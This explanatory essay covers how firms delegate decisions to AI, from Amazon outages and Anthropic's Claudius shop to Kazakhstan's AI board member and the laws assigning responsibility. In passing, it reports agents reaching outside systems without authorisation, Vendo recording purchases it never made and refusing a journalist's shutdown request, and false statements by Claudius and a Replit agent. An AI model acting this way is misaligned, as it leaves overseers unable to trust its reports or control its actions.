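In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. In the worst, customers could not check out or see account details and product prices for six hours, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. A briefing note for a meeting about the failures listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a wider "trend of incidents". It also mentioned uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", as quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). By the time of the meeting, the note no longer included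 the reference to AI-assisted changes.

Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's statement and the briefing note may both be accurate, because the statement was about outages within a single week and the note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Outsiders cannot tell how often AI contributed without the full list of incidents.

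Amazon's version is in some ways more worrying for anyone relying on human approval. The tool only advised, and the engineer had full authority to reject its advice. This was the first of the four steps of delegation, where people are supposed to have the most control. The advice may have looked authoritative because it came from the company's own documentation, and the engineer may not have known that the page was out of date. Amazon adds that its systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have. This resembles the missing limit at Knight, because a company can restrict how far the effects of a bad decision spread even when it cannot prevent the decision.

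Amazon disputes press reports about which approvals it restored. Fortune (2026) relays a report that Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the retail site's technology, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. Amazon's denial and NDTV's account could both be accurate if the reset applied to all changes, whether or not engineers had used AI.

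Extra sign-offs help only if the reviewers have time to read the code. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues had come to rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code-review software, described AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review but would have crashed his company's database. Only a reviewer who knew how that database worked could have spotted the problem.

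People with such knowledge are scarce, and AI-generated code adds to their work. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. Some Amazon engineers told the *Financial Times* that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents to handle each day. If the engineers are right, a company can lose oversight through layoffs even when it keeps every approval rule.

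### A payment agent without the power to pay

Companies that build AI agents have also struggled to contain them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems without authorisation. A firm can reduce its risk by ensuring that an agent cannot take the final, damaging step itself. Coupa, which sells software for managing company spending, does this with its payment agent.

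Coupa (2026) announced on 20 August that this agent "autonomously ran" 14 batches with 2,395 payments, totalling $20.1 million, in its first five weeks of live use. The agent selects approved invoices that are due and groups them for payment. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that a person or a separate system must approve the release before the money is sent. Coupa's announcement does not mention this step, and the word "autonomously" suggests that the agent sent the money itself. The evidence for the approval step is therefore the PYMNTS trade-press report.

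If the agent made Knight's mistake and repeatedly added the same invoices to a batch, the duplicates would wait until somebody released the batch, and an approver who noticed that the total was far too high could reject it before any money was paid. At Knight, each mistaken order became a trade almost immediately. The difference is partly because a supplier's payment can usually wait a few hours for approval, but a stock order often cannot wait a few seconds. Trading firms therefore need automatic limits to do the checking that a person can do in a payments department.

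A real review seems feasible at this volume. The average batch contained 171 payments worth about $1.4 million in total. At one minute per payment, an approver would need just under three hours for each batch, or about eight hours a week over the five weeks. Each approver would have less to review if the batches came from several customers. CFOtech attributes them all to one customer, but Coupa's wording leaves this unclear.

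Companies may not want to spend those eight hours, since they buy the agent to save labour. Coupa says one customer saved $2,000 in staff costs in a week for about $27 in AI credits. An approver who checks only the total and clicks "release" would preserve nearly all of that saving. She might catch a batch that was ten times too large but would probably miss one fraudulent invoice for $8,000, which is close to the average payment. Neither Coupa nor PYMNTS reports how often approvers rejected or changed a batch.

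When a separate system gives the approval, no person has to be involved. The system could still be a useful safeguard if it applies fixed rules that the agent cannot change, such as refusing duplicate invoices or new bank details, much like the automatic limit that Knight lacked. PYMNTS expects people to concentrate increasingly on such exceptions, including unusually large invoices and suppliers that nobody has paid before.

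The value of the final approval also depends on what happens earlier in the process. Another new Coupa agent compares invoices with their attachments and automates the decision to approve or reject them. At a company that uses both agents, software could approve an invoice and then place it in a payment batch. The employee who releases the batch might then be the first person to see the invoice, but assume that a colleague had already checked it.

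## AI in the place of managers, executives and directors

Coupa's agent prepares payments for someone else to release. A few organisations have gone further and given an AI system a manager's job or a seat on the board. Others have removed managers and announced that AI will take over their work. These cases come closest to the popular fear of a machine in charge, but an AI system's title does not reliably indicate how much power it has.

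### Anthropic's office shop

In early 2025 Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, and the staff called the AI shopkeeper Claudius.

Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs for help. Andon's staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

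The shop lost money. Anthropic lists errors that a human shopkeeper would be unlikely to make. Claudius did not take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It priced tungsten cubes, a craze in the office, without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

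On 31 March and 1 April 2025, Claudius also cited a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business. It still thought "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the failures. An AI manager would also only have to match people at a lower cost in some cases. Anthropic has an interest in this forecast because it sells the model, but it also tested the model.

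The second phase used newer models and better tools, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, for example. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, so it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

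Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. It granted about eight requests for every one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable despite the CEO. Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on them. Uber's paired reviewers had a similar problem.

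People caught several mistakes that both systems missed. The two were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire. After a muddled vote over the CEO's name, Claudius announced that an employee had become the actual CEO, and the project's overseers took the position back.

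Claudius had wide authority over prices, but Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that Claudius would always check with a person before buying anything. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and settled awkward disputes with customers. Anthropic does not give a cost for this help, so the better margins do not show that the shop could have paid for it.

### A shop with employees

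Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses to run. The best documented is Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that opened in April 2026 with an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

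Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, so it has had more power over people than Claudius did. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name, Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made deals with artists and changed the work schedule, all without a person's prior approval. The post also describes Luna reporting a broken checkout tool to "the Board". A language model's account of its own independence is weak evidence, as the Replit agent's false statements showed, but press reports agree that Luna chooses the products and sets the prices.

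Andon's co-founder and chief executive, Lukas Petersson, describes such businesses as having no human decision-makers, which is true of much of their daily running but not of the staff's employment. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company has said that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "for now". The post in Luna's name claims that the agent could "technically" fire people, but under Andon's arrangements a person would presumably have to agree.

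Being managed by Luna does not seem oppressive. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". His experience was very different from the constant monitoring that people may imagine when they tell Quinnipiac they would refuse to work for an AI supervisor. His account also suggests that Luna supervised very little. A shop with two or three employees and a patient owner is not evidence of how a warehouse would use the same technology.

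The early commercial results were poor. Luna made scheduling errors and placed large unnecessary orders, including for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*, from the news aggregator Particle, cites the founders' figures of roughly $15,000 spent on stock and about $2,000 in sales. Unsold candles still have some value, so the difference is not all loss, but the founders doubted that the shop would make a profit within three months.

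Petersson is more confident about vending machines, where he doubts people could do much better than AI. He concedes that cafés and shops are messier. One of Andon's agents, Vendo, struggled even with a buying task when about 25 *Fortune* journalists sent it requests before a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter of authorisation. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

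Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The refusal is less alarming than it sounds, because a purchasing agent that any customer could switch off would be badly designed. It would matter if Vendo had refused the same request from Andon Labs, or if Andon had no other way to stop the agent. Lichtenberg does not report a test of either.

### SKAI's vote in Kazakhstan

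In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government put an AI system called SKAI on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund holds state companies in oil, mining, transport and energy, and the government is its only shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI first took part in a meeting on 17 October.

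SKAI has one vote on a board that decides by simple majority. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, it took part in six of seven board meetings in 2025. For most of that time six people sat on the board with it, so its vote could decide a question only if they split three to three. A seventh person joined on 20 December. With seven people voting, SKAI's vote can change the result only if they split four to three and it sides with the three, which produces a tie.

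The government can also remove SKAI. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft Hong Kong listing document for a railway company the fund owns, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis" and says the government may end any director's powers early.

SKAI's independence is doubtful too. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write its prompts and that the public would never learn what they were. Whoever writes the prompts may influence the vote more than the software does. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as a member but not as one of the four independent directors.

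It is unclear whether SKAI can lawfully be a director. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons on a board and forbids directors to delegate their duties. The fund replied to a shareholders' association that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board. In Ospanov's view, that law determines who chooses the directors but does not determine who is eligible.

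Ospanov also asks who fills in SKAI's ballot when the board votes without meeting, as it did on 16 of 21 occasions in 2025. A person must upload the documents and may have to sign for the system, and a court could regard that as delegation. He advises investors to get written promises of compensation if a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

No published evidence shows that SKAI has changed a decision. The fund's account of the board's year lists attendance and the main subjects, but not how SKAI voted or whether it ever disagreed with the majority. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes a system that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008 to help directors make better-informed choices. SKAI formally has a vote, but the role described is advice, the first of the four steps of delegation. It could still influence the board by shaping what directors read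 before they vote, though only the minutes or the directors could reveal how much.

Other companies have made similar appointments. In 2014 the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments, and in 2024 Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company gave a system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer's seat. The table compares these systems with the AI managers.

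| AI system | Position | What it could decide | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius | Shopkeeper | Stock and prices, but not payments | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Seymour Cash | "CEO" of the same shop | Sales targets, refunds and credits | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Luna | Manager of Andon Market | Stock, prices, schedules and hiring | Andon Labs, the legal employer |
| SKAI | Board member | One vote | A majority of directors; the government |
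| VITAL | Board member | One vote on investments | Other board members |
| Aiden Insight | Board observer | Nothing | Not applicable |

The AI systems with grander titles have less authority. Luna, which runs a boutique, has more freedom to act than SKAI has on the board of a national fund.

### Block's plan to replace its hierarchy

A company can also hand managers' work to AI without giving the AI a title. Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, cut about 4,000 employees, or 40% of its workforce, in February 2026, according to Payments Dive. On 31 March its head, Jack Dorsey, published an essay on how AI could replace middle management. His co-author was Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia, who is also Block's lead independent director.

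In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha estimate that one leader can manage between three and eight people. A large organisation therefore needs several layers of managers, and each layer slows the flow of information. They argue that relaying this information has been the manager's main job. Block's employees work remotely, so their plans, discussions and code already exist as digital records. AI could use these to maintain a "world model", a constantly updated picture of what the company is doing, which any employee could consult without asking a manager.

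Dorsey and Botha want three kinds of jobs to remain, with no permanent middle management. Specialists would build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" would take charge of a particular problem, such as losing too many merchants, for perhaps 90 days. "Player-coaches" would help colleagues develop while doing technical work themselves.

This plan would give people much of the authority. A specialist could make decisions about her own part of the system without waiting for instructions, and a directly responsible individual could draw staff from other teams. Software would take over more on the customer side. In one of the essay's examples, software detects that a restaurant will soon run short of cash. It then puts together a short-term loan, without a product manager deciding to create one, and offers it to the owner before he or she has thought of borrowing.

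People would still make ethical decisions, deal with novel situations and handle cases where a mistake could be disastrous. The essay does not explain who would identify these cases. If the software sorts them, an employee can judge only the cases it passes on. A loan that looks routine to the software, like that of the bakery with the burst water main, may never reach her.

Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that earlier attempts to do without managers went badly. The music service Spotify moved back toward conventional management as it grew, the shoe retailer Zappos lost many employees, and the games company Valve found its flat structure hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha argue that these companies lacked a technology that could coordinate the work. This is plausible, but Block has yet to demonstrate it. They describe Block as being in the "early stages" of the change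 and expect parts of it to break.

Block has carried out the layoffs, but it has only announced its intention to adopt the new structure. Dorsey and Botha do not say how many of the laid-off employees were managers, which decisions the software now makes, or how often anyone overrides it. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether authority at Block has passed to AI, to the company's specialists or to its top executives.

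### Was AI the reason for the layoffs?

Companies may cite AI as a pretext for ordinary cost-cutting, since it lets them present layoffs as progress instead of admitting that they hired too many people or want higher margins. The order of events at Block lends this explanation some support. The company dismissed 40% of its staff, and weeks later its leaders described the system meant to coordinate the work as still in development. Amazon's vendor managers, by contrast, lost their authority to software that was already placing the orders.

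Dorsey denied that Block was cutting jobs because it was "in trouble". Its gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.87 billion, up 24% on the year before, according to the newsletter SavvyMonk's *Block Fired 4,000 People and Called It a Bet on AI*. These figures make financial trouble an unlikely motive, but even a profitable company saves money by employing fewer people. Dorsey and Botha warn that some companies will use AI only to cut headcount and improve margins "for a few quarters". They believe Block is different because of what it knows about its customers' finances.

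The pretext explanation is not proven either. Block may have cut jobs early because it expected AI to make them unnecessary, and its detailed plan is some evidence that its leaders mean what they wrote. Its later actions will be better evidence. If Block rehires managers or gives those who remain much larger teams, AI has not replaced the managers' work. Block should be able to show which decisions no longer need a manager if its software does coordinate thousands of people.

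The motive matters less for oversight than for Block's reputation. Even if the company cited AI only to please investors and software took over no decisions, the remaining managers would still have more employees and decisions to supervise, and less time for each.

### How team size changes a manager's job

A simple calculation shows how the number of managers depends on the size of their teams. In a company with one chief executive, everyone else reports to one person, so:

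Managers needed ≈ (employees − 1) ÷ people per manager

The table applies this to a hypothetical company of 6,000 people, roughly the workforce that Block's cuts would have left. It assumes teams of equal size and managers who spend 20 hours a week on the people who report to them.

| People per manager | Managers needed | Layers of management | Weekly time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500 | 7 | 5 hours |
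| 8 | 750 | 5 | 2.5 hours |
| 16 | 375 | 4 | 75 minutes |
| 32 | 187 | 3 | 38 minutes |

Doubling team size from 8 to 16 removes half the managers but only one layer, so the saving in wages is larger than the gain in speed that Dorsey and Botha emphasise. Each remaining manager also has half as much time for each person. A good information system could give back some of that time by replacing status meetings. It would help less with work other than relaying information, such as judging whether a quiet employee is struggling or whether a productivity score is unfair.

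Some of what managers do affects how employees respond to AI. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* analyses Gallup workforce surveys, which found that about 19% of American workers in early 2026 thought AI was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job. Workers who strongly agreed that they were respected, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven percentage points less likely to think so. These are associations, and having a secure job may itself make people feel respected. Still, they count against the idea that managers mainly pass on information.

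### Managers as gatekeepers

Many managers still decide how much their teams use AI. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) used a survey experiment to test what influences those decisions. The Melbourne Institute, an economic research centre, published their working paper, *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. In November 2025 the researchers recruited about 2,000 managers online, half in the United States and half in Britain. Each supervised at least one employee, and they ranged from first-line supervisors to senior leaders.

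More than 70% of the managers felt positive about AI, and about three quarters reported that their teams used it at least weekly. Over half expected it to make workers more productive without replacing them, while 13% expected it mainly to replace them.

The researchers randomly assigned each manager to watch one of three videos, all about two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about whether they intended to adopt AI, recommend it to others, and hire or lay off staff.

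The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already believed its message. But it made managers more willing to advocate AI if their teams made little use of AI or their executives gave it little support.

The video on job losses had a much larger effect, reducing managers' intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the neutral group's average, compared with half of the neutral group. The video's viewers saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI, and these two changes contributed about equally to the drop in intention.

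These managers' staffing intentions fell along with their AI plans, so they were not planning to replace employees with AI. Staffing intentions fell by 0.2 standard deviations, which put about 58% of the managers below the neutral group's average. Both drops were larger among those who had expected to hire. Merritt and colleagues suggest that such managers prefer to keep things as they are. Their analysis of the managers' beliefs could not explain the fall in staffing intentions.

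The experiment measured what people intended minutes after watching a video, not what they did at work. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. A manager who felt cautious after the video could still have approved a new AI tool the following week. The participants came from an online panel and were probably more comfortable with technology than most managers.

If the effect lasts, news about AI and job losses could slow the spread of AI inside companies even when executives want it. Merritt and colleagues cite a study of Pakistani football factories in which workers delayed the adoption of a cost-saving technology by misleading the owners about it. Managers with day-to-day authority can obstruct a change in similar ways to protect their teams or their own positions. Executives can overcome that resistance by persuading these managers or, as Dorsey and Botha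 propose, by removing the layer of management.

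## Who is held responsible for an AI-driven decision

Courts and regulators have mostly held companies, and sometimes named people inside them, legally responsible for decisions made by software, even when the software replaced managers. They have been less consistent about whether those people must have had any real control over the decision.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within days, but the airline refused it.

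In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its website chatbot. Air Canada never explained this argument, but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected the argument and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

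The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal, not a court. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have had a better defence. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal, and it provided no information about its type of chatbot.

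Still, the reasoning is conventional, since an airline would also have to answer for a clerk who carelessly gave the same wrong advice. Nobody at Air Canada checked the chatbot's reply before Moffatt relied on it, so no employee had decision authority over it, but the company remained accountable. But having to pay C$812 gives an airline little reason to check such replies unless many customers make claims.

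### When a credit score counts as the decision

Air Canada ran its own chatbot, but responsibility is harder to assign when one company calculates a score and another acts on it, because each can blame the other.

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A woman known in court as OQ was refused a loan by a lender, so she asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and it said that its clients made the actual decisions.

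The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on her case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, in December 2023. The case concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Uber drivers also relied on. The article applies if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

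SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated, and the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a score. For the third condition, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused consumer loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, the Court held that calculating it was itself an automated decision.

The Court was trying to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ would have had a right to an explanation only from the bank, which generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. Derek Mobley's argument that Workday acts as an agent of employers addresses a similar gap in American law.

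The ruling made such credit scores unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied, and left the German court to decide whether German law provided one. The German judges seriously doubted that it did, because the law regulated how companies used scores but not how agencies produced them.

The Court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score. Suppose an outside agency supplies the hypothetical bank's scores, and loan officers refuse 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The agency would probably be making automated decisions, even though an officer signs each refusal. If the officers telephoned applicants and approved 30 of the 100, the agency could argue that the bank made the decisions. The test does not depend on whether the scores are accurate, so the agency would still have to comply with Article 22 if the bank followed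 nearly all of them because they were accurate.

The Court ruled again on trade secrets in February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case of an Austrian customer with a good credit score. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied to her data. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

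### Article 22 and the attempt to rewrite it

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that companies must obey even if nobody complains. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, national or EU law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a company must at least let the person give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

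The baker could use these rights if she traded under her own name, since the GDPR protects individuals, not companies. The bank might refuse her within seconds and argue that automation was necessary for the contract. She could then ask for a human and explain about the burst water main. But she would have to know about the right and use it, and few of Cigna's patients were expected to appeal.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also have clarified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That would have made the bank's argument much stronger, because a loan officer can always decide on a loan.

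The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the change to the structure of Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change. The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarize that position and list many amendments to the GDPR, but none to Article 22.

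Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explained on 24 November that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had adopted its own position. Article 22 therefore remained in force unchanged, and the Commission's version could still return in the negotiations.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions as long as the company provides safeguards, and sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a British firm cannot avoid the safeguards by having an employee simply sign off.

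### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly helps people after software has decided about them. The EU's AI Act is meant to make supervision effective before the software decides, for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for hiring and managing workers and for judging individuals' creditworthiness.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table compares these duties with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer.

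| What an overseer needs | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system, and have authority to do so | Whether managers discourage overrides |
| Epistemic access | Overseers can understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its outputs, and have suitable training | How much time they get for each case |
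| Self-control | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias and have the necessary support | How heavy or monotonous the work may be |
| Fitting intentions | No specific duty | Whether pay or targets reward agreement |

The two articles cover the first two conditions well. A bank that sent officers' overrides to an unread mailbox would be breaking the rules. The provision on automation bias is weaker, since being aware of a bias does not necessarily prevent it. The Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee platforms' software from retaliation by their employers, but the articles give overseers no such protection. A loan officer with full authority to override could therefore lose her bonus for doing so.

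Article 26 also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems in use, suspend them if they present a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If those logs record when officers open and confirm each file, a regulator could calculate how long they spent on it, much as ProPublica did for Cigna's doctors. Companies that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act does not punish the overseer for missing an error.

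The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the EU adopted amendments on 29 June 2026 that postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Companies had expected the first set in August 2026. The amendments are separate from the changes to the GDPR, which are unfinished. Until December 2027, people in the EU who want to challenge an automated refusal of credit must rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and national law.

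### Naming a manager

A fine on a company may not change the behaviour of the executive who approved the system, so Britain's financial regulators also hold individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, regulators must approve the people in the most senior jobs, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the senior manager responsible for that area if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

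Under the regime, the senior manager responsible for a part of the business also answers for the AI it uses. A manager responsible for lending, for example, answers for the software that declines loans. She does not have to review each refusal, but she should be able to show that she asked how the software performed, gave reviewers enough time and acted on warnings.

A case about ordinary software shows how an executive could be held responsible for an AI system. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to check whether the main supplier was ready. Many firms could face the same criticism over AI, since most rely on outside suppliers' assurances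 about important systems.

Company directors have a broader duty to monitor risk. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or who set one up and then knowingly ignored it. Judges first described this duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety.

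By analogy, a health insurer's directors would risk liability if software helped refuse thousands of claims and nobody ever reported to them on whether the refusals were lawful. But shareholders rarely win these cases, because they must show bad faith, not just poor judgement. Directors who receive a quarterly report on AI, discuss it and reach a foolish conclusion have probably met the duty. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks, such as an algorithm that loses money lawfully.

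### How many people answer for the same system

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 84% of British financial firms using AI had a person accountable for their AI framework, the most common of the 16 governance measures listed. The result does not show how senior that person was or whether they could have switched off a system.

Firms often divide responsibility for particular uses of AI among several people or groups. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 72% held executive leadership accountable for use cases and their outputs, 64% held developers and data science teams accountable, and 57% the business staff who used the systems. Most named three or more people or bodies. In lending, for example, this may be sensible if the developer is responsible for testing the software, the loan officer for the individual file, and the executive for the decision to use the software. If nobody has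 written down these responsibilities, each can blame the other two when a loan goes wrong.

Regulators are also more likely than industry to hold the firm responsible. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2026 survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the financial institution, compared with 18% of industry respondents. A firm that expects its supplier to take the blame may put less effort into checking the supplier's system.

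The most direct evidence of a mismatch between responsibility and control comes from an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives. According to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*, two thirds had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise. Only 11% felt completely prepared for the scale at which their companies were deploying AI agents. In the previous year, their organisations had dealt with an average of 54 incidents in which an agent did something unintended or harmful and a person had to correct it. About one in six of these incidents, or roughly nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain.

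IBM sells products for governing AI, and technology chiefs who want larger budgets have a reason to describe their jobs as impossible. Technology chiefs are also better placed than most employees to slow a system down. But eight in ten said their chief executive was driving the changes they had to make, so refusing may be difficult. Under the British regime, an executive who knew she could not supervise a system and let it run anyway would struggle to show that she had taken reasonable steps.

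### The moral crumple zone

Executives have some influence over budgets and launch dates, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned about the operators below them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares these operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A moral crumple zone protects a technical system's reputation because blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system.

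Elish drew on accidents in highly automated settings, including the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Public accounts emphasised the serious mistakes the pilots made. Elish argued that automation helped cause those mistakes, because it left pilots with less practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

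Her argument closely fits what happened after one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that sets in when a machine does nearly all the work.

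The same case supports a reply to Elish. Vasquez could have watched the road, and that was her job. If the law excused every inattentive overseer because the work was dull, it would remove one reason to pay attention. Automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so holding overseers personally responsible may improve oversight when they have the means to act, but it would do little when a reviewer has too many files to read.

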